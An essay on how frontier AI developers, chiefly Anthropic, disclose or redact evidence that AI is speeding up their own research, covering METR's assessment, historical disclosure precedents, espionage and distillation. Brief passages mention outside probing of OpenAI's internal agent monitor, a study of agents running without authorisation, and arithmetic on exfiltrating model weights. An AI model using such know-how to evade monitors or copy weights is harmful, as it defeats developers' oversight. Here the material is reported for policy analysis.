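Investors can also press a company to disclose more than the law requires. Before the prospectus appeared, analysts at PitchBook (2026) wrote that they would lower one of their scores for Anthropic if it contained no credible plan for using several suppliers after 2029. They expected investors to keep discounting the shares for that risk. Shareholders who wanted a speedup figure could apply similar pressure by paying less for shares, but they would struggle to force disclosure by voting, because a company controlled by Anthropic's founders holds a special share with 50.1% of the votes on most matters that go to shareholders.

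### Confidentiality agreements and unpublished safety research

Many employees know roughly how much AI helps their company's research. Confidentiality agreements forbid them to reveal it, and trade-secret law lets the company sue if they take its methods to a competitor. These restrictions protect documents better than general knowledge. California, where several frontier developers are based, does not enforce most agreements that stop people from joining a competitor. *On closed-door AI safety research* quotes a former OpenAI employee as saying that breakthroughs tend to "diffuse around informally". So rivals may learn a good deal that the public never does.

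Non-disparagement agreements can also discourage criticism. OpenAI used to ask departing staff to promise not to disparage the company, and those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. It dropped the practice in 2024 after journalists exposed it. US rules bar companies from using such agreements to stop people reporting securities violations to the SEC, but a large speedup is not in itself a violation. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) called for clear protection for whistleblowers and outside evaluators because developers were systematically opaque in key areas.

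Developers keep some of their AI safety research private, even though sharing it could help competitors avoid a disaster that would hurt every company. *On closed-door AI safety research* suggests several commercial reasons for this. Customers may pay more for a model they consider safer than the others. If a law later requires better safeguards, a company that already has them gains an advantage. And a company that publishes a safeguard it finds too expensive to use invites criticism for not using it.

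Work may also go unpublished for innocent reasons. Writing a good paper takes time, and some safety techniques would also make competitors' models more capable. According to the essay, ordinary causes such as these probably account for most of the unpublished work.

Accounts from inside the companies differ. Calvin French-Owen, a former OpenAI employee, wrote in 2025 that the company had not published most of its safety work. Leo Gao, a researcher there, said it had published most of its research relevant to human extinction. Steven Adler, another former employee, had met resistance to publishing work that drew attention to that risk. These statements may all be true, because they cover different kinds of research and different teams. The *Financial Times* reported in April 2025 that Google DeepMind made "strategic" papers on generative AI wait six months before publication. Two researchers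 at Anthropic described a freer policy, though they said teams weighed the value of publishing against the effort.

Evidence about a research speedup is especially easy to withhold on safety grounds. A test of how well a model does research without supervision helps outsiders judge the danger, but it can also show a competitor which tasks are ready to automate. A developer can honestly cite safety as its reason for keeping the test private, even when secrecy also protects its lead, and outsiders can't tell which reason was decisive. *On closed-door AI safety research* proposes that auditors bound by confidentiality agreements should see all of a company's safety research and certify whether it publishes the critical parts.

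## What developers said about their speedups in 2026 and what they withheld

In autumn 2026, Anthropic let outside evaluators study confidential evidence about its speedup and publish their conclusions. The company had already published several accounts of its own that year, only some of which included the evidence.

### Anthropic's own accounts

In its February risk report, Anthropic argued that its models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. The report had no redactions for the evaluators at METR to comment on, but METR noted in an updated review that the argument relied heavily on unpublished material, including internal research tests, monitoring for signs of acceleration and a staff survey. Anthropic published only summaries of the results.

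The summary was wrong in one place because Anthropic had counted a missing survey answer as a "no". METR would probably have rejected the conclusion if it had relied only on what the report presented. It agreed because of other evidence, including its own tests of the model. It also thought Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI could speed up research a great deal long before it could do all of the research itself.

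Anthropic disclosed much more in its June essay. Besides the figures on code and staff productivity, it reported that Claude succeeded at 76% of its most open-ended coding tasks in May, up 50 percentage points in six months. It also said it had given a group of Claude agents an open problem in AI safety, whether a weak model can reliably supervise a stronger one. Two human researchers had closed 23% of the gap between the worst and best possible results in about a week. The agents closed 97%, using about $18,000 of computing power, although Anthropic added that the result did not carry over cleanly to full-sized models.

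Tom's Hardware pointed out that nobody had audited these figures. Each figure also covers only part of the research process. Anthropic wrote that AI made the company "move much faster", but didn't say how much faster its models were improving. It may have withheld that number because it would have interested rivals and regulators most, or it may not yet have had one it trusted.

Anthropic later published overall estimates in the system cards it releases with new models. According to Mowshowitz, the September card for Claude Opus 5.5 gave a speedup of at least 1.5, and the card for Haiku, a smaller model, gave about 1.7.

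### Just under two

The August risk report is the only document whose public and private versions outsiders have been able to compare, at least in part. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) reported that the public version put the speedup below 2x. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz praised Anthropic for revealing a lot that it did not have to, on the assumption that it was not silently leaving out the worst.

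The private version left open that the speedup might be higher. Brinsa reports that Anthropic thought its central estimate, just under two, was more likely too high than too low, which supports the public wording. But Brinsa also reports that METR calculated from the private figures that one of the company's leading indicators implied a speedup of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

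The difference matters because two is also the threshold for "dramatically accelerated" progress in Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy. METR thought the company might already have crossed it, but still agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low. Under the 2025 version of the policy, a model that could dramatically accelerate progress would have required costly protection against theft by state-backed attackers.

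A company that writes such a threshold, measures itself against it and faces consequences for crossing it has a reason to prefer results just below it. That doesn't show that Anthropic lowered its estimate for that reason. The open admission of doubt in the private version suggests that Anthropic's staff were candid with each other and with METR, and that the company left the doubt out only in the public version.

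By early November, Anthropic had told investors in its prospectus that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in its assessment or see the redacted evidence, read the published findings as showing that the company had already met it. Her reading is reasonable but not certain, because METR and the policy use different baselines. METR compared the current pace with the period from March 2024 to October 2025, while the policy uses the fastest sustained pace from before AI contributed much. If Anthropic had sustained a faster pace before March 2024 than during METR's baseline period, a doubling by METR's measure would be less than a doubling by the policy's.

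### What METR saw and concluded

The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked on the assessment from 12 August to 29 October. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR held about fifteen interviews and reviewed Anthropic's internal data on test scores, computing power, headcount and the use of AI. Anthropic also shared its own analyses of the speedup and forecasts for a future model. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave METR free use of its models, mostly for analysing data.

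Anthropic gave METR access to the evidence for its speedup. Anthropic could turn down individual requests, but the access still exceeded METR's expectations, according to Brinsa. METR did not ask to run the unreleased models, and Anthropic did not offer access to them.

The measurement METR was able to publish uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many tests into one score. METR compared how fast the scores rose before and after October 2025. It dated unreleased models by the day most employees could use them, so that they fitted on the same timeline as public ones. The answer depended a good deal on how METR did the calculation:

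| Basis | Pace since October 2025, relative to the earlier pace |
|---|---|
| Main analysis of the index | 1.9 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Same index, other reasonable assumptions | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 |
| METR's overall judgment, using all its evidence | About 2; 1.3 or 3 would not have been a surprise |

The confidence interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score, not the choice of which models to include or how to treat the difficulty of the tests, which is why the range in the second row is wider. METR offered two explanations for the low figure in the third row. Earlier scores for Anthropic's models may have been too low, which would make the later rise look steeper than it was, or Anthropic may tune its models to the tests less than other developers do. The tests are getting too easy for the newest models and cover only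 well-specified tasks, so a doubling on the index doesn't necessarily mean a doubling in the messier work of choosing what to research.

METR's staff did not all agree on the overall judgment. Still, Mowshowitz notes that the team had not expected to find much acceleration, so whatever they saw was strong enough to change their minds.

METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the gain, but called the figure substantially uncertain. It was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. But it thought factors other than AI had probably played a large part in late 2025, and one researcher told the team that hiring was probably the biggest of these. Anthropic's staff did not agree on AI's share.

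The research speedup includes only AI's share of the gain. If Anthropic's models improve at twice the old pace, they gain an extra year's worth of old-pace progress each year. AI would account for 0.8 of that extra year, giving a speedup of about 1.8. With the same share, the speedup would be 1.24 if models improved at 1.3 times the old pace, and 2.6 if they improved at 3 times the old pace.

One researcher told METR in an interview that people used to skip certain experiments because each took a day or two to set up, but that with AI they now tried many more. In informal Slack polls, the company's staff said that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work, but METR gave this figure very little weight. METR found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training on its own, although staff saw early signs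 that this might change soon.

### What Anthropic removed

Anthropic had the sole right to decide what to redact from METR's report. METR kept the right to state where a redaction affected its findings, and used it to list the evidence it could not describe. Bot Mutiny gives the main kinds:

- key intermediate measures, which lie between the raw data and METR's conclusions;
- estimates of algorithmic progress, meaning how quickly better methods reduce the computing power needed for a given result;
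- details of the bottlenecks that might limit further acceleration;
- details of forecasts.

These gaps weaken some of METR's conclusions more than others. Outsiders can examine the index and argue about whether the pace has doubled, but the claim that AI caused most of the increase is much harder to check because, as Cotra notes, Anthropic removed METR's reasons for believing it. Anthropic also redacted the analysis of bottlenecks, so although Mowshowitz summarises METR as having found none that would prevent further acceleration, readers can't tell how hard METR looked or what it ruled out.

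Companies that work with METR do not always redact this much. Earlier in 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, a pilot study of whether AI agents inside the companies might run without authorisation. Except where METR noted otherwise, the companies withheld nothing important to its conclusions. Developers may guard evidence about the pace of research more closely than evidence about how well they control their agents. But there is only one study of each kind, and the difference could also come from what the companies chose to share with METR in the first place.

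METR had also planned to check how Anthropic divided its computing power between making models more capable and making them safe. Anthropic dropped the check midway through the assessment, so no outsider verified the split. METR had not yet reached any conclusion, so the cancellation is not evidence that the split would have embarrassed Anthropic.

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* gives figures for how the company allocates computing power, how much of its AI R&D is done by AI, and how well people oversee its agents. Anthropic also says it will embed evaluators from several organisations to monitor measures like these, with access comparable to that of its internal risk teams. Until they do, the public has to rely on Anthropic's own account of how it allocates computing power.

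METR also had an incentive not to criticise redactions, because it acknowledged that doing so could affect its future access to companies. One member of its team had discussed a job with Anthropic during this period and declined an offer, so METR had a colleague without that conflict review the person's work. METR disclosed all of this, but readers who can't see the evidence still have to decide how much to trust the evaluators who saw it.

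### Two motives for one redaction

Anthropic said it made the redactions because the information could accelerate other developers. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder responsible for carrying out the company's scaling policy, defended them on X. According to Brinsa, McCandlish shared many of METR's conclusions and thought AI was speeding up the company's research, though he could not say exactly how much. He conceded that the redactions would make METR's work harder for outsiders to check, but said the missing details had commercial value and might help competitors speed up.

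METR reported Anthropic's reason without endorsing it, and said the public now had to rely on METR's judgment "much more than would be ideal".

McCandlish's two reasons are hard to separate. If the estimates of algorithmic progress showed a competitor that one line of research had worked unusually well, publishing them would shrink Anthropic's lead. It would also speed up the competitor, which would put pressure on everyone else to hurry. A company would redact the estimates whether it cared only about profit or only about slowing the race, so readers can't infer its motive from the redaction.

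An outsider could learn more from a case in which the two motives called for different decisions. The decision to publish the speedup figure may not be such a case, because either motive could explain it. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public when it let METR publish the figure, and a company that wanted to raise money would publish it. A company that feared racing might hide the figure, since rivals could learn from it that automated research works, but one that wanted to warn people would publish it. On 12 September, while METR was still at work, chief executive Dario Amodei called on the whole industry to slow the pace at which it improves its models, as Chan and Huamani report. A credible estimate that progress had doubled would support that call.

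The division of computing power is a better test. A rival would learn little about how to speed up its research from knowing what share goes to safety, so fear of racing is a weaker reason to withhold that figure than avoiding criticism. But Anthropic may have dropped the check for a mundane reason, such as the staff time it took, and it has published its own figures on the subject, so the episode justifies only some suspicion.

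Anthropic's position also has a practical problem, whatever its motives. In its June essay, the company wrote that it expected to slow down or pause if other leading developers did so in a way it could verify, but warned that training runs are much easier to hide than missile silos. To verify that a rival had slowed, Anthropic would need to know the rival's internal test scores, use of computing power and rate of algorithmic progress, or trust an inspector who did. Under such an agreement, Anthropic would have to let rivals or an inspector see the same information about itself, which overlaps heavily with the evidence it removed from METR's report.

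Some people want officials to see the redacted material now. Mowshowitz accepted the redactions as necessary to get any report at all, but he backed a proposal by the journalist Kelsey Piper that Congress subpoena Anthropic.

### Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Chinese developers

Google DeepMind, by contrast, reported in October 2026 that it had seen no significant speedup in its own AI progress, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026). AI wrote most of the company's production code, but people still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. The company's internal index of capabilities had risen at a steady rate, and it credited Gemini 4 Argon's above-trend score to more computing power and investment in its organisation. The model's documentation, cited by the forecasting company FutureSearch, lists both of Google's warning thresholds for automated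 AI research as not reached.

A month later, Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the lab's leaders, sounded much less reserved. He called recursive self-improvement, loosely defined, a major factor in the lab's recent gains, in an interview reported in The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026).

The two statements can both be true. Research gets harder as the easy ideas run out, so AI could do a large share of the work and still only keep progress on its old trend. The pace may also have picked up after the company finished its October analysis. But each statement also suits its audience, since a finding of no speedup reassures regulators and an interview about faster releases can impress customers and recruits. Nobody outside Google has published an assessment that would show which statement describes the lab better.

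OpenAI's best-known statements are about milestones. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, predicted an autonomous research intern by late 2026 and a fully automated research system by 2028 (Lermen, 2026). OpenAI has since announced the intern. Rivals and investors can learn from such a milestone what the company's AI can do, but not how much faster its models improve as a result. An intern that does days of skilled work might double the pace of improvement, or it might add much less because the company lacks the chips to run all the experiments it produces.

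Besides joining METR's pilot study, OpenAI let outside evaluators from METR and Redwood Research spend three weeks probing the system that monitors its internal agents. They found weaknesses, and OpenAI says it has fixed those that affected systems in use. Like the pilot study, this exercise was about control of the agents and did not address the pace of research.

Some Chinese developers publish the kinds of information that Anthropic protects most. When DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025, it published a paper on how it had trained the model and let anyone download it. Rivals could copy the methods and test the model, but they could not work out how much of DeepSeek's research was being done by AI, or whether the company had a better model in-house.

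Ranking these companies by their visible redactions would therefore be a mistake. Anthropic's stand out because it commissioned a report on its speedup and let METR mark where material was removed. A developer that never invites evaluators to study the question has nothing to redact. The few cases from 2026 show that a developer will release a speedup figure while withholding the evidence, and will give an evaluator a less reassuring account than it gives the public. They can't show how common either practice is, because almost all of them come from Anthropic, the only one of these companies that let an evaluator study its speedup.

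## Can a speedup be reported without showing rivals how to get it?

On 4 December 2026, Anthropic refused to give a committee of the British Parliament the evidence it had redacted from METR's assessment. In *METR’s Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic* (White, 2026), a letter to the committee's chair, the company repeated that the material could accelerate other AI developers. Most arguments for secrecy also assume that revealing a speedup helps rivals reproduce it. Whether revealing it helps them depends on which layer the developer reveals.

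### What a rival learns from each layer

Knowing that something works is different from knowing how to do it. Anyone who read a newspaper in August 1945 knew that an atomic bomb worked, but very few people could have built one.

A rival can learn from a speedup figure that automating research speeds it up, and roughly by how much. By 2026 rivals mostly knew this already, since all the leading developers were using AI in their research. A rival that hears a company's rate of progress has doubled still doesn't know which of the company's many changes caused the speedup. At most, the rival's research managers can use the figure to argue for a bigger budget.

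Evidence of a speedup may show rivals where to look for their own. Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026), in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, warn that a developer that reveals how it divides its computing power could give away its research strategy, or that it has begun training a new model. The estimates of algorithmic progress that Anthropic redacted might do the same. Other evidence gives away very little, such as models' scores on public tests, which developers routinely publish. Charnock and colleagues also see little risk in reporting what share of changes to the training process a human expert reviews. This figure would reveal a lot about how far the company had automated its research but almost nothing about how it had done so.

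Sometimes the best evidence would reveal the method. Anthropic attributed the jump in capability that came with Claude Mythos Preview to human research, not to help from AI, after interviewing the people who made the advances. It called the interviews its most direct evidence, but also the evidence it was "least able to substantiate publicly" because of the details involved.

A rival that learns the methods can skip most of the experiments that failed, though it still needs chips, data and people who can make the methods work at full scale. With access to the model, a rival could benefit without knowing the methods. It could have a strong research agent work on the rival's code, or train its own model on the developer's model's answers, which is called distillation. A developer could limit both by giving access only to selected researchers and monitoring what they do.

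### How much a hint saves

Suppose a rival has ten research directions to choose from and knows that exactly one works, but not which. It tries them one at a time. It is equally likely to succeed on any attempt from the first to the tenth, so on average it needs

(1 + 2 + … + 10) ÷ 10 = 5.5 attempts.

Suppose a rival lab has ten possible research directions, only one of which works, and tries them one at a time in random order. It needs (1 + 2 + … + 10) ÷ 10 = 5.5 attempts on average to find the one that works. If a published report lets the lab rule out five directions that don't work, the average falls to (1 + 2 + … + 5) ÷ 5 = 3 attempts, a reduction of 2.5 attempts, or 45%.

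The bare news that something works can be worth more. Suppose the rival had thought there was only a 50% chance that any of the ten directions worked. It would expect to make 5.5 attempts if one did and ten if none did, or 7.75 on average. If success were worth 12 attempts, a 50% chance of it would be worth only 6, so the rival wouldn't start. Once another company announces that one of the ten has worked, the rival can expect a success worth 12 attempts after an average of 5.5, so it joins in even though the announcement contains no clue about which direction is right.

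A rival that already believed the speedup was possible learns nothing from the figure alone, and benefits only if the supporting evidence hints at which research direction produced it. Most frontier developers already believed this by 2026, so the evidence is more valuable to them than the figure. A government or company that has not yet decided whether to invest may get more from the figure. If a rival has the resources to try every candidate direction at once, the hint saves it computing power but no time.

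### The Smyth Report

In 1945, the US government had to decide how much to say about the atomic bomb. General Leslie Groves, who directed the Manhattan Project to build the bomb, had asked the physicist Henry DeWolf Smyth in 1944 to write a public account. The government released the Smyth Report, *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes* (Smyth, 1945), on 12 August, six days after the bombing of Hiroshima.

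Smyth wanted scientists and engineers to be able to explain the new weapon to their fellow citizens. Groves also wanted the report to show the project's staff how much they could say. They could freely discuss anything in it, but he warned in the foreword that anyone who disclosed more without permission risked severe penalties under the Espionage Act. James Chadwick, the head of the British scientists on the project, was alarmed when he read the text, but came to accept that such a report might be necessary to protect the facts that mattered.

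Smyth and Richard Tolman, Groves's scientific adviser, worked from written rules. A fact had to be important for understanding the project or of real use to American scientists. It also had to meet at least one of these conditions:

- Competent scientists already knew it, or could work it out once they knew that the project had succeeded.
- It had no real bearing on making bombs.
- A group of 15 scientists, at most five of them senior, could discover it within a year in a well-equipped college laboratory.

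The first condition took into account what the bombing of Hiroshima had already revealed. The third considered how much effort someone else would need to rediscover the information. Under these rules, Smyth could include a good deal of nuclear physics but had to leave out most of the metallurgy and much of the chemistry. He could describe the general problem of designing the weapon, but not how the project had tried to solve it.

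Readers who wanted to start a similar programme still got a short list of methods to try, most of them good. The project had pursued five ways of making material for a bomb, four that separated the useful form of uranium from the rest and one that produced plutonium. All five had worked as far as the project took them, although it dropped one, the centrifuge, after the pilot stage.

Soviet translators had a Russian version typeset by mid-November 1945. A state publisher printed about 30,000 copies in January 1946, and many of the scientists and engineers on the Soviet bomb project received one. They consulted it several times when they ran into obstacles. Bertrand Goldschmidt, a French nuclear weapons pioneer, later called the details invaluable to any country starting such work, because nothing helps more in a wide field of research than knowing in advance which approaches can succeed.

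One of the American deletions backfired. The first printing contained a sentence about how some products of fission "poison" a reactor by absorbing the neutrons that keep it running. Groves had it removed from the edition Princeton University Press published soon afterwards. The Russian translators worked mainly from the Princeton edition, yet their version includes the deleted sentence word for word. Someone had evidently compared the two texts and learned which sentence the Americans regretted publishing. METR faced a similar difficulty in 2026, when it found some of Anthropic's redactions hard to describe without revealing what they were meant to hide.

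Historians can't easily tell how much the Soviet Union learned from the report and how much from its spies. Lewis Strauss, a member of the US Atomic Energy Commission, called the publication "a serious breach of security" in 1947. Goldschmidt thought it wise on balance, because total silence would have made the public eager for information and led to leaks. Both could be right if the report helped the Soviet project but prevented leaks that would have helped it more.

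### How other developers reproduced o1

On 12 September 2024, OpenAI announced o1, a model trained to reason at length before answering. The company said it had used reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many problems and training strengthens whatever led to success. It published graphs showing that o1 did better with more of this training and with more time to think. But it did not publish the training method, and showed users only a summary of the model's reasoning, partly to protect its competitive advantage.

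DeepSeek previewed its own reasoning model 69 days after OpenAI announced o1. Alibaba followed about a week later, and Google in December. On 20 January 2025, 130 days after OpenAI's announcement, DeepSeek released R1, which roughly matched o1 on several tests of mathematics and programming.

OpenAI's hints had still left rivals to search for the method. Many outsiders guessed that o1 explored a branching tree of possible steps, or that OpenAI had trained a second model to grade each step. DeepSeek reported that it had tried both ideas without much success. It succeeded mainly with a simpler method, giving the model problems whose answers a computer can check and rewarding it for getting them right. After DeepSeek published this, a group at Berkeley needed less than a week and about $30 to reproduce the basic effect in a small model that solved number puzzles. This was much easier than building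 R1, but it shows how little searching remained once the method was public.

The announcement wasn't the only reason DeepSeek moved so quickly. DeepSeek had published work on reinforcement learning for mathematics seven months before o1 appeared, and the press had been reporting on OpenAI's reasoning project since 2023. Mark Chen, a research leader at OpenAI, said that DeepSeek had independently found some of the core ideas behind o1. OpenAI also said it had evidence that DeepSeek had trained on the outputs of OpenAI's models. If so, access to those models also helped. DeepSeek later denied that R1 had learned from OpenAI's reasoning examples.

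OpenAI also revealed more than a speedup figure, because it named a family of methods and let its competitors use the finished product. A developer that says only that its research goes twice as fast does neither. So the quick reproduction of o1 is a good reason to guard methods and model access, but a weak reason to hide a speedup figure.

### What partial disclosure protects

A developer can also reveal part of a layer, or reveal it late or to a few people.

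| Form of disclosure | What it protects | What the public must take on trust |
|---|---|---|
| Conclusions without evidence | Clues about which research paid off | That the evidence supports the conclusions |
| Delayed release | The developer's lead, until rivals catch up | That nothing urgent happens in the meantime |
| A range in place of a figure | The exact value and small changes in it | That the developer didn't choose the range to hide something |
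| A confidential report to an evaluator or government | Everything, unless it leaks | That whoever reads it is competent and independent, and will act on it |

In its letter to Parliament, Anthropic called the loss of outside checking a trade-off that it continues to assess. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, objects that if evaluators publish only their judgments, nobody can tell a rigorous evaluator from an overly friendly one. Cotra argues that readers should have to trust that evaluators aren't lying, but not that they made the right call on every difficult scientific question. Cotra thinks METR's report on an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, came fairly close to this standard, although METR left out its code and prompts.

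Cotra also reports that AI developers learn about each other's work mainly from what they publish, because exchanging details in private is socially and legally hard. Researchers at these companies read their competitors' risk reports for practical lessons about safety, but the reports usually lack the detail that would make them more useful. If a competitor struggles to copy a safety technique from such a report, it would probably also struggle to copy a research agent from a general account of what the agent achieved.

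If a developer delays publication, the public still gets the evidence eventually. Charnock and colleagues suggest that developers first tell auditors and regulators how an internal model is related to their public ones, then publish this after a short delay. Smyth and Tolman's third condition suggests that the delay should last about as long as a competent rival would need to find the same thing alone. But a delay leaves the public further behind when research is fast. If a company's models improve at twice the old pace, a report published six months late misses as much progress as used to take a year.

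Reporting a range instead of an exact speedup protects a company the least, because a rival would hardly change its plans on learning that the speedup was 1.9 rather than 1.6. Withholding exact figures is more useful for quantities that reveal strategy. For example, a company could say that the share of its computing power going to internal research had risen by half in a year, without giving the share. For the speedup itself, the choice of range matters a great deal. If Anthropic had written "between 1.5 and 2.5" instead of the "not yet by a factor of 2" that Brinsa quotes, it would have shown readers how uncertain it was without giving rivals any more help. An outside body could fix the ranges in advance so that companies couldn't pick the ones that suit them.

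Confidential reports can include the most detail. According to Charnock and colleagues, laws in California and New York already require large developers to send regulators confidential quarterly summaries of catastrophic risks from internal use, but these don't have to include a speedup figure. Confidentiality may also make companies more willing to investigate themselves, because they won't have to publish an embarrassing result. But a regulator with no access to the internal models can't easily check what it receives, so a developer could understate its speedup. Charnock and colleagues think developers have little incentive to mislead, because a false report would still be on record if the truth came out. This would deter a developer only if it expected someone to see the internal evidence eventually.

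An evaluator inside the company could see that evidence at the time. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic announced that it had begun giving a METR team access like an employee's, and said that evaluators should hold no equity in the company they evaluate. The public would still depend on what METR chose to report and was allowed to report.

Parliament has asked for similar access. On the day Anthropic refused the committee's request, the chair, Liam Byrne, wrote back. Byrne (2026) accepted that there was a case for not publishing commercially sensitive material, but argued that Anthropic could still show it to the committee in confidence, and asked for a copy by 11 December. Anthropic's stated reason applies to this request only if the material might reach others through a leak or a spy.

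## Does disclosure expose a developer to espionage?

Even a figure that teaches rivals nothing about methods might tell a foreign intelligence service whom to rob. The argument goes like this:

1. A published speedup tells foreign services which developer has something worth stealing, and when.
2. They can steal it, whether it is the model itself, the methods that trained it or the results of experiments.
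3. A thief with enough computing power can use it to catch up.

There is good evidence that people steal from AI companies. The evidence that a published speedup would make them steal more is much thinner.

### Stealing a model and stealing a method

A model's weights are the numbers that training adjusts and that determine how the model responds. A thief who has them can run the model without the developer's permission or safeguards. If the model is a good research agent, the thief can immediately use it to help develop the next model. The thief still needs chips, though, and with a tenth of the developer's computing power can run only about a tenth as many copies.

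Model weights are harder to steal over a network because the files are so large. A model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, takes up a terabyte. If the developer limits traffic out of the machines that hold it to one megabyte per second, a thief needs a million seconds, or more than 11 days, to copy it, and someone may notice in that time. Anthropic introduced such limits in May 2025. They don't stop an insider who can plug a drive into the right machine, since a terabyte fits on a USB stick.

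A 20-page description of a training method might take up 60 kilobytes, which could be sent under the same limit in less than a tenth of a second. An employee could also remember it. A list of failed experiments would be just as easy to take.

A thief who steals a model's weights catches up with the developer only briefly, and the faster the developer's research goes, the sooner the stolen copy is out of date. A stolen method stays useful until someone finds a better one, but the thief needs people with the skill to make it work. A stolen AI research agent could supply some of that skill and help the thief build a better agent.

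### Known thefts and insider cases

Between May 2022 and April 2023, the Google engineer Linwei Ding copied more than 2,000 pages of confidential files to a personal cloud account, according to China Money Network's *US Sanctions Five Chinese Entities Involved in Theft of Google Trade Secrets* (2026). Ding later founded a company in China and told potential investors that he could build an AI supercomputer by copying and modifying Google's technology.

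A jury convicted Ding in January 2026 of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets. In August, the judge threw out the espionage counts because prosecutors had not proved that Ding intended or knew that the theft would benefit the Chinese government, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026). The judge upheld the theft counts, which Ding is appealing, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*. In the ruling, quoted in Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*, the judge called the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble", but Ding kept it up for almost a year. He also began years before developers were publishing research speedups, so he didn't need a published speedup to know that Google had secrets worth stealing.

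In the second case, OpenAI staff found an audio recorder on 30 September 2026, hidden in toilet paper and plugged into the back of a television in an executive conference room. Meetings there often covered unpublished information about the company's technical progress and capabilities, according to the US Department of Justice's *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026). Prosecutors charged Abdulrahman Alfozan, an engineer who had no authority to attend those meetings, with intercepting conversations. They allege that he was in frequent contact with a member of the Saudi royal family. According to CBS News' *Ex-OpenAI engineer accused of planting bug in office* (2026), they also allege that a Saudi military official bought the plane tickets that Alfozan's wife and son used to leave the country.

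Alfozan has pleaded not guilty, and his trial starts on 20 January 2027. Prosecutors have not charged him with espionage, and OpenAI found no proof that he took source code or customer data, according to *Ex-OpenAI engineer in bugging case faces January trial* (Constantin, 2026).

If the charge is true, someone took a serious personal risk to hear what OpenAI's leaders said in private, which may well have included how fast the company's research was going. That would support the view that spies value such information. But if a company has already published a figure, nobody needs to spy to learn it.

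*The New York Times* reported in 2024 that a hacker had broken into OpenAI's internal messaging system in 2023 and taken details from employees' discussions of the company's technology. The hacker did not reach the systems where OpenAI builds its models.

Commercial rivals face similar accusations. OpenAI alleges that a former employee transferred more than 100 files about an unreleased device before returning to Apple. Apple says its own review found no evidence of this, according to Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Claims Ex-Employee Sent 100+ Secret Device Files to Personal Accounts* (2026).

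Nobody has shown that any of these people took a frontier model's weights. They mostly targeted documents and conversations, which are easier to take. But the public hears only about thefts that somebody noticed, so these cases can't show how often a skilled intelligence service succeeds.

### Distillation

A competitor can also copy some of a model's abilities without breaking in, by training its own model on the answers (distillation). On 8 September 2026, three US agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Alibaba, of doing this. NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026) alleges that the six had extracted billions of tokens (short pieces of text) from American models since late 2024, and that the Chinese government probably knew. The companies allegedly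 used a grey market of resellers, called "transfer stations", to get around regional restrictions. The agencies concluded that distillation was the core of these companies' strategy and made developing a frontier model much faster and cheaper.

They also reported that MiniMax, one of the six, had used Anthropic's programming tool, Claude Code, to develop its own software. A company that does this gets some of the research speedup directly, because the American model does part of its work.

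China's Ministry of Commerce rejected the accusations as groundless the next day, according to *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (Chen and Li, 2026), an article in the state-run *Global Times*. The ministry described distillation as a neutral technique used by developers everywhere, including American ones, and threatened countermeasures if the United States acted against Chinese companies. Chen and Li also object that the advisory gave no evidence.

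At least one detail in the advisory looks wrong. It lists Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025, but Anthropic did not release that model until September 2025. This may just be a mistake in the dates. The ministry mainly defended distillation as normal rather than denying that Chinese companies do it, so the sharper disagreement is over whether it is wrong and how much it helps. In November, Reuters quoted an unnamed US official as saying that Washington saw distillation as the main reason Chinese models had narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers told Reuters that it was one factor among several.

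A developer can't prevent distillation by hiding how much AI speeds up its research, because competitors can find out which public models are good by using them. Keeping a research agent in-house does protect it, because outsiders can't query it. For public models, the agencies recommend that companies look for suspicious accounts, share what they find with each other, and subtly alter the answers they give to suspected distillers.

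### How well developers protect their secrets

In 2024, Sella Nevo and colleagues at RAND, an American research institute, described 38 ways to steal model weights and defined five levels of security against them. The first level should stop amateurs, the third should stop criminal gangs and many insiders, and the fifth should stop the highest-priority operations of the most capable states. They judged that no developer could reach the fifth level at the time, and that doing so would take years of work and help from governments.

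Developers have since set their own security standards. Anthropic's 2025 standard aimed to stop most attackers but did not cover sophisticated insiders or states that specifically targeted the company. Google DeepMind's 2025 framework recommended RAND's third security level for models that substantially accelerate AI research and the fourth for models that can fully automate it. Under a framework like Google DeepMind's, a developer that announces a large speedup also reveals that it should already have strong security, so a developer without that security has another reason not to disclose the speedup.

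A standard shows what a company intends to do, but outsiders have little evidence of how well the company succeeds. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee who founded the forecasting group AI Futures Project, told Rodriguez in *Daniel Kokotajlo on AI 2027* (September 2025) that, according to security staff at leading companies, the Chinese state had probably already infiltrated the companies and could take anything it really wanted. He thought the companies had not adopted stronger measures because those would slow them down. His account is second-hand and more than a year old, but his sources had little reason to exaggerate their own failures.

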